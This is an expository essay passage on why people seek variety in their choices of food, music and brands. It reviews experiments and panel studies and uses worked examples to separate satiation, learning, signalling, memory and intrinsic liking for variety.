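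The order of the snacks is better evidence here because it comes from a very similar experiment. If the noise is the same in the second and third weeks, a student who starts with her favourite is as likely to choose a different snack in the second week as in the third. The order ABA should then be no more common than AAB, and so should make up at most half of the cases with two kinds of snack. In Read and Loewenstein's simultaneous groups, it made up 65 percent.

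The Halloween result doesn't fit random choice either. A child who picks two bars independently, with the same chance of picking each kind both times, will get one of each at most half the time, so the chance that all 13 children would do so is at most about 1 in 8,000. Noise does explain the students' changes of mind quite well, however. Their impressions would have been clearer when the day came, so more of them would have preferred their favourite. Read and Loewenstein found this shift towards favourites and took it as evidence that the students had overestimated satiation.

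Salisbury and Feinberg's warning therefore still holds, although their explanation is incomplete. A gap between advance and immediate choices doesn't by itself show that people expected their tastes to change, since greater noise or weaker concern about the future could produce it. These may well account for part of the gap, especially for people who have no strong favourite. But they can't explain the order of the snacks or what the children did, and they aren't a rational response to uncertainty, because making more scattered choices for next month doesn't insure a person against anything.

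### How quickly the items follow each other

If people overestimate satiation because they treat long gaps between items as short ones, they should judge satiation correctly when the gaps are short. Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011), in *Is variety the spice of life?*, tested this with music and photographs.

An initial experiment tested whether a gap affects how much people enjoy repetition. Online, 106 people heard either their favourite song nine times or a random mix of their top three songs over nine plays. When the songs played back to back, people who heard the mix enjoyed the experience more. With a one-minute break between songs, those who heard only their favourite enjoyed it more.

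In the second experiment, 70 students made playlists of ten classical pieces from a library of nine. Some chose all ten in advance, and others chose each piece just before hearing it. With a two-minute gap between pieces, those who chose in advance made more varied playlists and enjoyed their music less. When the pieces played back to back, the two groups' playlists were about equally varied, and choosing in advance did not reduce satisfaction.

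In the third experiment, students chose 16 photographs from a set of 12, to view with breaks of 0, 30, 60 or 90 seconds between them. The 138 students in the analysis were again split between choosing in advance and choosing one photograph at a time. Those who chose in advance picked about the same variety whatever the length of the break, while those who chose one at a time picked less variety as the breaks got longer. The groups differed clearly only at 90 seconds, and the overall evidence that the difference depended on the length of the break was marginal (p = 0.098).

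This pattern fits time contraction well, since the students who chose in advance acted as if the breaks weren't there. It fits extra noise less well. If choices for a more distant future are noisier, students who chose in advance should have picked more variety when the slideshow took longer, and they didn't. The results also suggest that bracketing alone doesn't create a gap, because choosing everything together made no difference when there were no breaks. But the audio tracks in *Which Is Better* also came one after the other, and people still chose more variety when they chose together. Perhaps someone who has just heard a song already thinks of the next one as part of the same set, so choosing one at a time doesn't fully separate the choices.

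Breaks of a minute or two won't always be enough. Galak and colleagues mention a study in which Dutch participants ate the same pasta with curry meat sauce once a week for ten weeks and still got tired of it. Some of the variety such people plan in advance may therefore be right for them. Someone who has coffee every morning probably won't plan tea for next Monday, so they may show no bias.

### Offering the same items one at a time

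The practical test is to offer the same items one at a time and see how much of the variety disappears. A canteen that takes orders on Sunday for the whole week could, in some weeks, let the same customers choose each evening instead. The two dishes, their prices and the number of dinners should stay the same, and neither dish should run out. Any variety that disappears probably came from hedging, misjudging satiation, bracketing or noise in choosing for later, rather than from wanting to eat varied meals.

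In Read and Loewenstein's standard groups, students who chose in advance picked an average of 1.27 kinds beyond the first, while those who chose each week picked 0.61, about half as many. The remaining variety isn't necessarily intrinsic, since a student who chooses on the day can still have a passing appetite for peanuts, be tired of chocolate or want to try something new.

The choices must be separated by the time between meals. If customers add one item after another to the same order, they may choose more variety than if they picked a ready-made set. *Bundle Selection and Variety Seeking* attributes this partly to how many ways there are to pick a mixture. Someone who makes a bouquet of four flowers from tulips and roses can pick them in 16 orders, 14 of which give a mixed bouquet. If a florist displays one bouquet of each possible combination, only 3 of the 5 are mixed. A customer who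 doesn't mind which flowers she gets is therefore more likely to end up with a mixture if she picks them one by one. The paper also suggests that such customers may take the many ways of getting a mixture as a hint that a mixture is normal.

Customers who choose each evening might also get less variety than they really want. Nadia would still order soup twice a week because she keeps the whole week in mind, but a more forgetful customer with the same wish might have curry every evening and regret it on Saturday. The canteen can guard against this by showing customers what they have already had that week and how many dinners are left. Read and Loewenstein's reminders raised the average only from 1.61 to 1.66, which suggests that few of their students were missing variety they wanted.

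## Trying things in order to learn

Even when people choose items one at a time, they still have a practical reason to vary their choices. A customer who chooses a dish each evening may order an unfamiliar one to find out whether she likes it. She gives up some expected enjoyment now for information that can only help her with later choices, so this reason for variety should weaken as fewer choices remain, while a liking for variety itself need not.

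### One bowl of stew

Suppose Tess has just moved to a town with one restaurant. She knows its curry is worth 6 to her on any evening. She has never had its fish stew, and she thinks there is a 0.3 chance it will be worth 10 to her and a 0.7 chance it will be worth only 2. She would find out which by eating one bowl.

On average, the stew is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, so if she were eating there only once, she should order curry. If she will eat there for N evenings, she can order stew on the first and then keep to whichever dish she prefers. Each later dinner is worth 10 if she likes the stew and 6 if she doesn't, because she then goes back to curry. That averages 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2. Her total is 4.4 + 7.2(N − 1) = 7.2N − 2.8, compared with 6N for curry every evening, so trying the stew gains her

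1.2N − 2.8.

Trying the stew would lose her 0.4 over two evenings, but gain her 0.8 over three and 21.2 over twenty. She should therefore try it if she is staying for three evenings or more, even though she will probably dislike it. She gains only if she is free to go back. If her first order committed her for the whole stay, the stew would be worth 4.4 every evening and she should never try it.

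After the trial, Tess either returns to curry for good or switches to stew for good, so a record of twenty dinners would contain at most one that differed from the rest.

Variety lasts longer if one bowl isn't enough to judge a dish, for instance because the cook has off days. Tess might then need several bowls, and her orders would become more uniform as she grew surer. If her first bowls happened to be bad, she might also go back to curry too early and never get the evidence that would correct her. A long run of repeat orders therefore shows that a person has stopped exploring, but she may not have found her favourite.

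### How a learner's orders differ from Nadia's

Tess should try the stew if she has three evenings left, but not if she has two. A longer stay also makes less promising dishes worth trying. Suppose the kitchen has a pie that would be worth 7.2 to her with probability 0.3 and 3.2 otherwise, which again averages 4.4. If she tries it, she gives up an average of 1.6 on the first evening, as with the stew, but gains an average of only 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36 on each later one. The pie is therefore worth trying only if she has at least six evenings left. In a stay of five evenings, Tess would try only the stew, while in a stay of twenty she would go on to the pie if the stew disappointed her.

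People who vary their meals will try more dishes in twenty evenings than in five, so a comparison of people with short and long stays has to cover the same evenings, such as the first three. Nadia, who simply likes having both curry and soup in a week, would order the same dinners this week whether she was moving away next month or in ten years.

The stew and the pie are equally good on average, and Tess would rather try the stew only because she is less sure how good it is. If the pie could be worth only 5.8 or 3.8, she would have no reason ever to try it, since neither is above 6. A learner therefore mostly varies her choices by trying unfamiliar options, whereas Nadia alternates between two dishes she has known for years. But trying unfamiliar options is not enough to identify a learner, because a person who likes new experiences for their own sake will also order what she hasn't had before.

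Timing helps to separate learning from boredom. In a stay of seven evenings, Tess gains 5.6 by trying the stew on Monday, and each evening she waits reduces that gain by 1.2. By Saturday, with two evenings left, the stew is no longer worth trying. So a learner seeks less variety over time, while a bored or satiated diner seeks more with repetition, and Nadia's variety-seeking should neither fall nor rise. But a learner can start trying things again if the restaurant hires a new cook or she forgets what the stew was like, which was Keon's explanation for switching among familiar items.

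The difference is clearest when people can learn about a dish without ordering it. If the kitchen gives Tess a taste of the stew when she arrives, she orders her better dish from the first evening and averages 7.2 throughout. She never orders a dish just to find out about it, so she avoids the loss of 2.8 from learning at dinner. Nadia would keep ordering soup whatever the kitchen let her taste.

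The free information has to come before the choice, because promising it for later can increase *preference learning*. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) reports a laboratory test in which people who thought from the start that one answer was likelier than the other bought more information when they expected to get some free later. This could happen if, for example, a diner is nearly sure that she dislikes stew and would need two good reports to change her mind. She wouldn't pay for a single report, because she would ignore it. If she knows that a second one is coming free, the first becomes worth buying. A canteen that wants to check for learning should therefore hand out tastings before anybody orders, not promise them for next week.

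### Fifty rounds of music

Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning by consuming in the lab*, looked for exploration in people's choices of music. They asked 68 people to choose between four familiar styles (pop and rock, classical, rap and R&B, and jazz and blues). Another 72 chose between traditional music from Africa, America, Europe and Asia, which few of them were likely to know. In each of 50 rounds, participants picked a style without knowing which track they would hear, listened to one minute of the track, and rated the experience on a ten-point scale. They also received a recording of ten tracks that reflected their ratings, which gave them a reason to rate honestly.

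The experimenters measured how concentrated a person's choices were by squaring the share of each style and adding up the squares. The sum is 0.25 for someone who chooses the four styles equally often and 1 for someone who always picks the same one.

| Rounds | Concentration, familiar | Concentration, unfamiliar | Average rating, familiar | Average rating, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 5.66 | 5.07 |
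| 13–25 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 5.82 | 4.96 |
| 26–50 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 5.47 | 4.72 |

Both groups varied their choices most in the first twelve rounds, and the group with unfamiliar music varied them more throughout, as we would expect from learners. Some of the early variety looks deliberate. A person who picked among four styles at random would score about 0.31 on average over twelve rounds, because chance makes the shares uneven. The unfamiliar group averaged 0.29, so they seem to have spread their choices across the styles more evenly than random choice would produce.

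Lévy-Garboua and colleagues then fitted models of a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options and learns about each one only by choosing it. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine.) In their models, a person starts with a guess about how much she likes each style and corrects it after each track:

new estimate = (1 − ρ) × old estimate + ρ × latest experience.

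The weight ρ is large when she is unsure about the style and shrinks as she hears more of it, so later tracks hardly change her mind. If her initial uncertainty about her average liking for a style equals the variation in her liking between its tracks, her first track gets a weight of 1/2, her second 1/3 and her third 1/4.

The models also allow for satiation. They add α/(1 + n) to a person's enjoyment of a style, where n is the number of times the person has heard it, including the current track. For rap, the estimate of α was 2.68, which adds 1.34 to the first track, 0.54 to the fourth and about 0.13 to the twentieth. The extra enjoyment never returns, whereas in McAlister's account of soft drinks a person's appetite recovers after a break. The formula would describe the pleasure of novelty as well as it describes satiation.

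Finally, each choice has a random part, which the experimenters interpret as exploration. A model without it, in which people always picked the style they expected to enjoy most, fitted much worse. The best model let the random part shrink from round to round. It started larger in the unfamiliar group but halved faster, in about 13 rounds rather than 19. When the music was unfamiliar, people who scored highest on openness, a personality trait, had a random part 5 times as large as those who scored lowest, compared with 3.4 times when it was familiar.

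By these estimates, 61.5 percent of choices in the unfamiliar group departed from the style the person should have expected to enjoy most, compared with 44.7 percent in the familiar group. Random choice would give 75 percent in the unfamiliar group, which had four styles, and about 67 percent in the familiar group, where the models merged classical music with jazz and left three. Choices among unfamiliar styles were therefore closer to random, but both groups often departed from their apparent favourites.

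The difference between the groups is better evidence of learning than the percentages themselves. The random part includes every choice that expected enjoyment doesn't explain, so a participant like Nadia, who wanted some jazz in her session for the sake of a mixture, would count as an explorer. But the difference could also have another cause, because people who can barely tell the styles apart may choose among them almost at random, whether or not they hope to learn anything. Outside judges sorted over 88 percent of the familiar tracks into the correct style, but only 52 to 61 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

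Exploring early didn't clearly help either. In the unfamiliar group, people who spread their first twelve choices widely and people who didn't both gave an average rating of 4.87. Tess gains from trying the stew because it might be much better than curry, but three of the four unfamiliar styles turned out to be about equally popular, so there was little to gain from finding the best of them.

People who listened to familiar music still varied their choices a good deal. Their concentration of 0.52 in the last 25 rounds was about what we would see if everybody divided their time equally between two styles. Nobody in this group chose randomly all the time, but some kept mixing styles. Those who had spread their early choices widely gave higher ratings on average, 5.68 compared with 5.43. Among the others, the average rating fell from 5.81 in rounds 13–25 to 5.14 in rounds 26–50. Lévy-Garboua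 and colleagues conclude that mixing protected people from satiation. This is plausible, but people chose for themselves how much to mix, and those who like many styles would both mix more and tire less.

Learning probably explains some of this variety as well. Participants liked classical music and jazz more than the experimenters had inferred from how often they usually listened to them, so they still had something to learn about familiar genres. This inference is rough, since people may seldom play music that they know they like. The rest of the variety could be satiation, noise or a liking for variety, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Everyone had 50 rounds and nobody got free information, so it also didn't test whether the number of rounds or free information affects variety.

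### New detergents in Sioux Falls

Shoppers also respond to prices and habits, which can look like learning. A family that buys a new brand when it comes out and then drops it may have disliked it, wanted a change, or bought it only while it was cheap. Osborne (2007), in *Consumer Learning, Switching Costs, and Heterogeneity*, separated these explanations by fitting a model to the purchases of 519 households, using supermarket records from Sioux Falls, South Dakota. The records run from December 1985 to August 1988, a period in which three new liquid laundry detergents, Cheer, Surf and Dash, reached the shops.

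In the model, past purchases affect a household's next choice in two ways. Until it has bought Cheer, it acts on how much it expects to like Cheer, and afterwards on how much it actually likes it. Its utility from a product also changes by η if it bought that product last time. If η is positive, the household is reluctant to switch. If η is negative, it prefers a change, which is how Osborne defines variety seeking. Learning therefore depends on whether a household has ever bought the product, while the effect of η depends only on its last purchase.

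Learning and the effect of the last purchase, η, are hard to tell apart just after a launch, but easier to tell apart much later, once households have finished learning. Suppose a household bought Tide on its last shopping trip because it was on offer. If that purchase makes the household more likely to buy Tide again today, η is positive, and if it makes it less likely, η is negative. Once η is known, the remaining pattern after a launch can be attributed to learning. If households are learning, more of them will buy the new brand and then leave it than will do the reverse. The share of recent buyers who buy it again will also rise over time, because at first most of them are trying it out and later most of them like it.

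About 84 percent of households had a positive η, meaning they preferred to stick with what they had bought. Before trying the new brands, households had similar expectations of how much they would like them, but their tastes differed widely afterwards. For Cheer, the variance of their liking rose from about 0.36 to 2.59. Osborne simulated a market in which households knew their own tastes from the start, and the new brands' market shares rose by 24 to 58 percent. In the first twelve weeks the rise was smaller, at 9 percent for Cheer, partly because many households were already buying it to find out whether they liked it.

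This is a good example of people varying their purchases with hardly any liking for variety. The published version of *Consumer learning, switching costs, and heterogeneity* (Osborne, 2010) estimates the average cost of switching at about $1.35 in 1985 dollars, or 30 percent of the price of an average pack. Most households never bought the new brands, but those that did were much more likely to switch away after their first purchase than after later ones.

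We can't conclude that the other 16 percent of households liked variety. The model assumes that η follows a bell curve, which with this average and spread must put some households below zero whether or not any belong there. Larger households also had a lower η on average, which Osborne suggests may be because their members wanted different products, like the father and daughter with their yogurts. We also wouldn't expect many people to want variety in laundry detergent, so the result doesn't carry over to food.

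When Osborne left out η, the term for households' like or dislike of switching, the estimated effect of learning on the new brands' shares fell to between 10 and 34 percent. Households that dislike switching try fewer new products, so a model without η underestimates the effect of learning. For products where people like switching, the same model would overestimate it.

### When finding out becomes the point

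Suppose it is Tess's last evening in town, and she still hasn't tried the stew. She can't use what she would learn from it, and she loses 1.6 on average by ordering it. If she orders it anyway because she would hate to leave without knowing what it's like, she has a motive that the calculation doesn't include.

Her curiosity may still exist because learning is useful. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* proposes that information matters so much to long-term reward that evolution or development may have made seeking it valuable in itself. Boredom would then signal that there is little left to learn from the present activity. *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem* calculates how much a forager should value information when it meets new options one after another, and also suggests that curiosity and boredom may signal this value.

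The origin of a motive doesn't determine whether it is instrumental for the person who has it. People probably get hungry because eating keeps them alive, but a diner who wants a curry isn't usually thinking about survival, and she would want it even if a pill could feed her. Likewise, Tess may want to know what the stew is like with no further purpose, although her ancestors were curious because it helped them find food. The three-part test concerns her own reasons, so under it she can count as wanting knowledge for its own sake.

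That still doesn't make her an intrinsic variety seeker, since a spoonful from a friend's bowl would do just as well. The table shows how she would behave if she wanted better dinners, knowledge, a new experience or variety itself.

| What she wants | Orders the new dish on her last evening? | Orders it after a free taste has told her that she prefers curry? | Goes on alternating between dishes she knows well? |
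|---|---|---|---|
| Better dinners later | No | No | No |
| To know what the dish is like | Yes | No | No |
| A new experience | Yes | Yes, once | No |
| A varied week | Only if no familiar dish would do for a change | Yes, if she needs a change | Yes |

The existing evidence doesn't show whether people seek information for its own sake. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* reports three experiments that varied how much information a task offered. People were more bored when there was little useful information, and those who were more bored explored more. But someone who cares only about later rewards should also leave a task once she has nothing left to learn from it, so these results fit a purely instrumental motive too. To distinguish the two motives, an experiment would have to offer people information they could never use and see whether they gave up something to get it.

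*Preference Learning in Consecutive Experimental Auctions* came closer to testing curiosity, because people paid to learn. They bid in four consecutive rounds for chocolate bars, mangos and irradiated meat. Their high bids for unfamiliar foods seemed to come mainly from wanting to learn whether they liked them, not from the novelty of taking part in an experiment. But the bidders could have used this knowledge when they next went shopping, so a food they could never buy again would have been a better test.

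Psychologists also dispute whether boredom makes people look for information, and some studies link it to low arousal instead, as Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019) acknowledge in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*. They built a learning program in which boredom does have this effect. The program receives a reward whenever its predictions improve, so it moves on from familiar outcomes to ones it can't yet predict. Versions with this form of boredom learned to predict their surroundings better than versions with other kinds of curiosity. But the reward runs out once there is nothing left to learn, and the program then has no reason to vary its actions.

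Music may be harder to classify, because learning could be part of the enjoyment. *Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences* reports that people preferred melodies that were neither too predictable nor too surprising, and connects this with the pleasure of learning. If that is right, a listener enjoys a song less once she knows it by heart because she has nothing left to learn from it. She then switches out of a kind of satiation, rather than giving up enjoyment to gain information.

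## Testing whether variety is wanted for its own sake

Suppose Nadia eats dinner every evening in a canteen that always has both curry and soup, and she orders curry most nights but soup twice a week. She doesn't need to guard against either dish running out, and after years of eating both she has nothing left to learn about them. Even so, she may not want variety for its own sake. She could be tired of curry by Wednesday, want the other diners to find her interesting, or wrongly believe that she will enjoy a varied week more. Researchers have tried to separate motives like these from a liking for variety itself, either by asking people why they switched or by measuring how much they enjoyed what they switched to.

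### Asking people why they switched

In *Consumers' Variety Seeking Tendency with Respect to Foods*, Van Trijp and Steenkamp (1992) argued that an intrinsic desire for variety can't be inferred from behaviour alone, because varied behaviour has too many possible causes. They wanted to measure the desire itself. Van Trijp's thesis presents VARSEEK, a questionnaire for this purpose that asks only about food.

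The VARSEEK questionnaire was checked against a large consumer panel that recorded which brands people bought and why they switched. People with high VARSEEK scores were more likely to make switches that counted as true variety seeking, relative to both repeat purchases and switches made for other reasons. The second comparison is more useful, because a questionnaire that only identified people who switch brands often would also predict switching for a discount.

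A liking for variety will show in someone's purchases only if the alternatives are good enough. In *Why Switch?*, Van Trijp, Hoyer and Inman (1996) therefore examined whether the type of product helps explain true variety seeking. According to the thesis, people in the panel sought variety more when they cared little about the purchase, saw little difference between the brands, had little loyalty to any of them, and bought the product largely for enjoyment.

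All four traits distinguished variety seeking from repeat buying, and three also distinguished it from derived switching. The exception was seeing little difference between the brands. This makes sense, since someone who finds two coffees nearly equal loses little by switching, whether for a change or for a coupon.

Van Trijp also expected these traits to matter most to people who strongly like variety, because other people wouldn't switch for its sake anyway. This held for purchases people cared little about, but the result was the opposite for small differences between brands. Perhaps two nearly identical coffees offer too little variety to someone who wants it.

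A liking for variety may affect what people buy even when they aren't shopping for excitement. *Analyzing variety seeking behavior using panel data* used a Hong Kong panel's purchases of rice, milk, instant noodles, toilet tissue, toothpaste and liquid soap, and found that people's need for variety predicted how much they varied their purchases. But the number of alternatives on offer also predicted this, and a wider choice can lead people to switch more even if they don't want a change.

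In *When consumers switch brands*, Mazursky, Labarbera and Aiello (1987) followed purchases in five product classes over several stages. They compared people who switched for a price cut or coupon with people who switched for reasons such as wanting to try a new brand. Those who switched for a deal did so even when they were very satisfied with their last brand, but they had weaker intentions to buy the new one again. Those who switched for a change tended to be less satisfied with the brand they left.

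We wouldn't expect this from Nadia, who is satisfied with Monday's curry when she orders soup on Tuesday. People who leave a disappointing brand to try a new one are more like Tess, the newcomer who tried the fish stew in case it was better. Mazursky and colleagues call this motive intrinsic, but it would disappear if the switchers already knew what the new brand was like.

Some evidence suggests that satisfied people switch too. *What Happens When Satisfied Customers Need Variety?* (2018) found that, for products Chinese consumers buy for enjoyment, satisfaction and need for variety each affected their intention to switch brands. However, intending to switch is easier than switching, and many people who say they would like a change keep buying the same brand.

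A serious weakness of all these studies is that they rely on people to know and report their own reasons. Ruth, Nadia and a diner who is sick of curry could all truthfully say they chose soup because they "felt like a change". Someone who took a different brand without thinking may also invent a reason when asked for one, and wanting variety is an easy reason to give if the usual brand was in stock at its usual price. The match between VARSEEK scores and stated motives doesn't remove this doubt, because the same person supplied both. Someone who thinks of herself as liking variety will probably say so both on the questionnaire and when she explains her purchases.

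### Leaving a favourite song

Ratner and colleagues measured enjoyment directly in five experiments. People in a computer lab listened to short clips of classic rock songs and rated each one as they heard it.

Their first experiment tested whether the ratings could detect satiation. Participants heard either their favourite song repeatedly or their favourite mixed with their least favourite. Galak and colleagues report that the repeated song was a 45-second clip played 15 times in quick succession, and that people began to enjoy it much less after the sixth play. Mixing in the least favourite song prevented this decline.

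The second experiment tested whether people enjoy a song more after hearing a worse one. If they did, the added enjoyment could make up for having listened to the worse song. Participants heard songs after a less preferred song, after a more preferred song or after silence. Hearing a less preferred song first didn't make the next song more enjoyable.

The third and fourth experiments compared how much people enjoyed a sequence of songs while listening with how they rated it afterwards. Each participant in the third heard two sequences with more variety, which included more songs they liked less, and two with less variety. They preferred the less varied sequences, both while listening and afterwards. The fourth experiment used longer sequences, eight songs rather than four according to Xing's *Notes on Ratner et al (1999)*. People again enjoyed the varied sequences less while listening, but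 rated them more highly afterwards.

In the fifth experiment, participants chose the songs themselves. *A Variety of Effects* (Brown and Feinberg, 2004) describes the design and re-analyses the data. Each of the 59 participants first rated 12 popular songs on a 100-point scale, then chose a song 20 times, hearing and rating each one. They made ten choices from a set of three songs and ten from a set of six, which contained three good songs and three they had rated low. The table shows which songs they chose and how much they enjoyed them.

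| Song's rank in the set | Share of choices, set of three | Average rating | Share of choices, set of six | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.9% | 81 | 35.3% | 82 |
| 2 | 29.2% | 64 | 25.8% | 68 |
| 3 | 20.9% | 39 | 16.0% | 42 |
| 4 | | | 8.7% | 29 |
| 5 | | | 7.5% | 19 |
| 6 | | | 6.7% | 19 |

With three songs available, people chose the best one only half the time, and a fifth of the time they chose a song that they rated 39. Ratner and colleagues had added three weak songs to make a larger set of six, expecting nobody to choose them, but 38 of the 59 participants chose the worst of the six at least once. If we weight the ratings by how often people chose each song, average enjoyment falls from about 67 with three songs to about 59 with six.

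### Whether the favourite wore out

In the first experiment, people enjoyed their favourite song less after repeated plays, but in the fifth, enjoyment didn't fall significantly when people had three songs to choose from. Ratner and colleagues therefore concluded that people weren't switching to escape satiation. The number of plays explains part of the difference. Someone who picks her favourite half the time hears it about five times in ten choices, and in the first experiment enjoyment took six plays to drop.

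Brown and Feinberg did find satiation in the fifth experiment once they accounted for how often each person had heard each song. They estimated that a song's rating changes by about 2.7n − 1.0n² points after n earlier hearings. The rating is a point or two above its starting level at the second and third hearings, about one point below it at the fourth, about 12 below at the sixth and about 20 below at the seventh.

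Gaps between plays matter too. In Galak and colleagues' experiment with nine plays of a favourite song, ratings fell steadily when the plays came back to back, but not significantly when they were a minute apart. In the fifth experiment, people rated each song and chose again before the next one started, and they often heard other songs in between. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* reports that enjoyment of repeated things declines in three different patterns, and that each person tends to show the same pattern for different things and at different times. An average over 59 people can therefore look flat even if some of them were getting tired of their favourite.

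A more serious problem is that people's favourite song may have stayed enjoyable because they kept switching to others. If so, they may have been choosing songs they liked less to avoid tiring of the favourite, which would be an instrumental reason for variety.

We can roughly check this using Brown and Feinberg's curve. Suppose the three songs start at 81, 64 and 39 and each wears out at the estimated rate. A listener who wants the most enjoyment from ten plays should then choose the first song six times, the second four times and the third never. A seventh play of the first song would be worth about 61, slightly less than the fourth play of the second. On average, people actually played them about five, three and two times. Satiation could therefore explain nearly all the plays of the second song, but not the two plays of the third.

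This calculation is approximate, because the starting values are averages over all the plays and the curve comes from a single small experiment. Still, the third song is so far behind that better figures are unlikely to close the gap. Most of the choices that need another explanation are choices of clearly disliked songs.

### Valued in itself, bought for the memory, or a mistake

People may value variety itself. In that case, Nadia would also give up some enjoyment for a varied sequence. A rating of each song can't measure what she gets in return, because she values the whole sequence, but the rating people give afterwards might. On this view, the participants in the fourth experiment accurately remembered how much they had enjoyed each song, but also thought that a varied set was better to have heard.

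The third experiment is some evidence against this, since people preferred the less varied sequences even in retrospect. But four songs may be too few for anyone to mind a repeat.

Brown and Feinberg doubt that people were seeking variety at all. In their analysis, people became more likely to choose a song the more often they had already heard it, whereas someone who wants variety should become less likely to. They suggest that the extra songs distracted people from their favourites, which would explain why the favourite's share fell from 50 to 35 percent when the set grew from three songs to six. Distraction is a less convincing explanation of why people with only three songs chose the worst of them a fifth of the time.

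Their evidence that people preferred repetition is also weaker than it looks, because their model of choice accounts only for whether a song was the person's favourite. Someone who has already chosen a song four times probably likes it. If she likes it nearly as much as her favourite, her repeated choices would look like a habit.

Brown and Feinberg also estimate that people enjoyed the same song about 12 points more when they picked it from six songs than when they picked it from three. If this is right, people may remember varied sets fondly because such sets really make each song more enjoyable. However, the averages for the top three songs in the table differ by only one to four points. The rest comes from a statistical correction for people rating only the songs they chose.

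The correction relies on a result that the unrecorded influences that made a person more likely to choose a song also made her enjoy it less, with a correlation of about −0.96. That is hard to believe of people who are mostly picking songs they like, so the size of the effect is doubtful. Even if the effect is real, it concerns the number of songs available rather than the number people heard, so the participants would be more like Iris, who enjoys a long menu, than like Nadia.

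A second possibility is that people accept less enjoyment now in exchange for a better memory. Bhargave (2016) argues that when people evaluate an experience after a delay, their judgment depends more on how they felt about its novel parts and less on how they felt about the familiar ones. This would explain why a varied sequence seems better in retrospect.

Keinan and Kivetz (2010), in *Productivity Orientation*, propose that some activities and products attract consumers because they offer new experiences to collect for an "experiential CV". They attribute this to people's desire to use their time productively. A person with this motive wants variety only as a way to have a good collection of experiences.

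But a collector wants new experiences. Once she has had the soup, another bowl adds little to her collection, whereas Nadia orders it again next week. Participants in the song experiments also kept returning to songs they had already heard and disliked. Ratner and colleagues showed that people remember long varied sequences more fondly, but not that anyone chose variety for that reason.

Their memories could also have misled them. Xing's notes describe variety seeking as a strategy that people learn because they remember its results as better than they were. Someone who recalls last week's mixed playlist too fondly will put together another, be disappointed by it, and forget the disappointment. She would be making a mistake, unlike someone who deliberately chose variety for the sake of a good memory.

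*Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) provides the best evidence that people make mistakes of this general kind. It reports seven studies with 3,356 participants. In the first three, participants visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game once. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others did it again. The first group predicted less enjoyment than the second experienced, even when enjoyment did decline with repetition.

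In the last two studies, participants gave something up to avoid repeating an option they would have enjoyed at least as much as the new one. An observer who saw them do this might have concluded that they valued novelty for its own sake.

O'Brien argues that people who have done something once think they have seen all of it, although there is more to notice. The size of the error depended on how complex the activity was, and the new things people discovered on a second visit accounted for much of it. The finding is therefore hard to apply to a 45-second rock clip or a familiar curry, which have much less left to discover. The Citizen quotes him as saying that the novel option is better in many cases, and that people might sometimes overlook how enjoyable and cheap a repeat can be.

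A rule such as "don't have the same thing twice" works well for songs played back to back and for courses in a single meal, but people who apply it to dinners a day apart make the mistake that Read and Loewenstein called time contraction. If the song participants were following such a rule, they may have expected to tire of their favourite much sooner than they would have.

The song experiments can't distinguish between the three explanations, because all three allow people to choose songs they enjoy less and remember the mixture fondly. The explanations differ in what people would do if they knew how much enjoyment they had given up. If they had chosen variety by mistake, they would stop, but under the other two explanations they would continue.

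### Choosing in front of others

People may also vary their choices because of what others will think. Sela, Hadar and colleagues (2019), in *Variety-Seeking and Perceived Expertise*, cite 2002 work by Rebecca Ratner and Barbara Kahn on public and private consumption, which linked varied selections with seeming interesting. Someone who believes that variety makes her seem interesting has this reason to vary her choices only when others can see them. If her choices become more uniform in private, the difference measures how much variety she chose for her audience.

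Sela and colleagues show that an audience can also make people choose less variety. In their first study, 212 people read about someone who had bought a box of 16 gourmet chocolate truffles in either many flavours or only a few. People who knew little about such chocolates rated the buyer of many flavours as more of a connoisseur, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. People who knew a lot rated the buyer of few flavours higher, by 0.62 points. Novices took variety as a sign of wide knowledge, whereas experts took a narrow selection as a sign of discernment.

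In the second study, 209 students each filled a gift bag with 12 truffles from 20 bowls for a charity auction. The researchers told some of them to show expertise and the others to make the bag as attractive as possible. Trying to show expertise led novices to choose more variety and experts to choose less. Both effects were modest, at about 0.03 on the Herfindahl index, roughly the difference between eight flavours in equal numbers and six or seven. The index is the sum of the flavours' squared shares, so a lower number means more variety.

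The third study used ten invented brands of craft beer, so no one could know which were good. Half of the 134 participants could win $25 if a panel of experts judged their gift basket to show the most expertise, and the other half could win it if consumers found their basket the most appealing. When trying to impress experts, novices again chose more variety and experts chose less, and the effects were about three times as large as with the truffles.

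The truffles and beers were all for somebody else, so these results are evidence about variety as a signal and tell us little about what people like to eat. In the truffle study, participants' own liking for variety, measured with a questionnaire adapted from Van Trijp and Steenkamp's, didn't predict how varied a bag they filled. This is some evidence that the questionnaire is valid, since people who like a varied diet have no particular reason to give a stranger a varied gift bag.

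The results show that we can't simply subtract some variety from public choices to find out what people want in private. An expert who loves trying different beers may order the same one all evening in front of other experts. An experiment on intrinsic variety seeking should therefore let people choose in private and make it clear that nobody will judge their choices. Participants in the song experiment knew that the researchers were recording their choices, and a few may have thought that picking the same song ten times would look odd.

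### What a clean demonstration would need

A convincing experiment would have to show that a person knowingly gives up enjoyment for variety and gets no other benefit from it. A canteen could run one with diners who already know its curry and soup well. They would choose between the two in private each evening and rate their dinner after eating it.

The song experiments couldn't establish the first of these points for each choice, because people rated only the songs they chose. If Nadia orders soup on Wednesday, we need to know how much she would have enjoyed the curry that evening, after the dinners she had already had. The canteen could find out by serving the other dish for a randomly chosen tenth of orders. Suppose that when Nadia orders soup, she gives it an average rating of 6 if she gets it, and gives the curry an 8 if she gets that instead. This would show that she was not satiated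 with curry and did not just feel like soup. Any annoyance at getting the wrong dish would lower her rating of the curry, so the true difference is probably larger.

A small difference in enjoyment between the dishes would not be enough to show that she wants variety for its own sake, because a person who likes both nearly equally might alternate by accident. The canteen could therefore discount the curry slightly and see whether she still orders soup. The largest discount she turns down would also measure how much she values a varied week.

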